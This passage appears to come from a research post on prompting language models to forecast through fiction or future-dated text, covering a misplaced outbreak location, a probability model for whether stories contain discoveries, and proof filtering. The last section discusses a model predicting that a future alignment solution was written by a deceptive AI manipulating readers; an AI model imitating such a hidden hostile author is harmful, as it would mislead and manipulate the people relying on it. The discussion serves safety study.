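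The model seems to have treated the headlines as ordinary news and interpreted the new virus as a bad flu, the closest match in its training data. This is closer to reading them as a counterfactual present than as fiction. However, all of its fine-tuning examples were real news articles and its prompts had no date field, so there was little to suggest fiction. The darker tone doesn't show which reading the model used, because a thriller about an epidemic would also describe many infected people.

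Even if the model took the headlines for real news, it still lacked the knowledge to write about them accurately. Given a headline about the virus spreading between people in China, it placed the outbreak in "southern China's Hebei Province". Hebei is in the north, and the real outbreak began in Hubei. GPT-4's fictional Oscar night, by contrast, was mostly right. Whether a model treats a prompt as fiction is therefore partly separate from whether it gets the content right.

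### Why a story can leave out the discovery

Success in predicting Academy Award winners through fiction doesn't imply that a story from 2050 would contain useful research. In a scene of the awards ceremony, the presenter has to name one of five nominees, and that name is the entire forecast. But a story about a mathematician who proves a famous theorem can describe the sleepless nights and the applause without including any of the proof, and few readers would miss the proof.

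The difference can be written as a product:

P(text contains the discovery) = P(author tries to set it out) × P(the attempt is correct)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of stories about a great proof include the proof, that 99% of research papers do, and that a model's attempts at the proof are correct 10% of the time. The model would then produce a correct proof in one of every 1,000 stories and about one of every ten papers, so reading the prompt as fiction makes a correct proof about a hundred times less likely. An Oscar forecast largely avoids this problem because the prompt asks for an announcement, which would almost always name a winner whether the model read the prompt as fiction or not.

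A user can raise the first factor by requiring the content, as the Powell prompt did by having Powell state the figures "one by one". A story prompt could have the mathematician write out every step. Without such a requirement, even a text that isn't obviously fiction can leave out the substance. GPT-3.5's ARC report, for example, never included the promised solution.

The second factor depends on what kind of author the model is imitating. A novelist can guess the Best Actor winner about as well as anyone else who follows film news, but usually can't prove a new theorem. Requiring every step of the proof doesn't solve this, since the model may write the sort of false proof a novelist would invent. Hubinger and colleagues similarly point out that a model that predicts only the present might be capable of superhuman work and still not produce it, because nobody alive would plausibly have written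 it.

People can sometimes check a discovery without waiting for a future event, as they must with a forecast. If one story in 1,000 contains a correct proof, a user with a proof-checking program could generate several thousand stories and keep a proof that passes. This filtering works only for results that are much easier to check than to find, and a proposed method for making AI systems safe may not be one of them.

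It may also be safer if models don't predict the future. Hubinger and colleagues call this failure "not necessarily a bad thing", because the future probably contains more powerful AI systems than the present, and some of them may be hostile. If a user asks for a complete solution to AI alignment published a year from now, a model may predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers. Even a rough imitation of that AI's text could be dangerous, just as it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying to act like a hostile AI. Having the model predict only present-day text reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. A complete solution published today would be so surprising that a hidden AI might still be the best explanation, though the further in the future a page is dated, the less surprising the achievement needs to be to suggest one.
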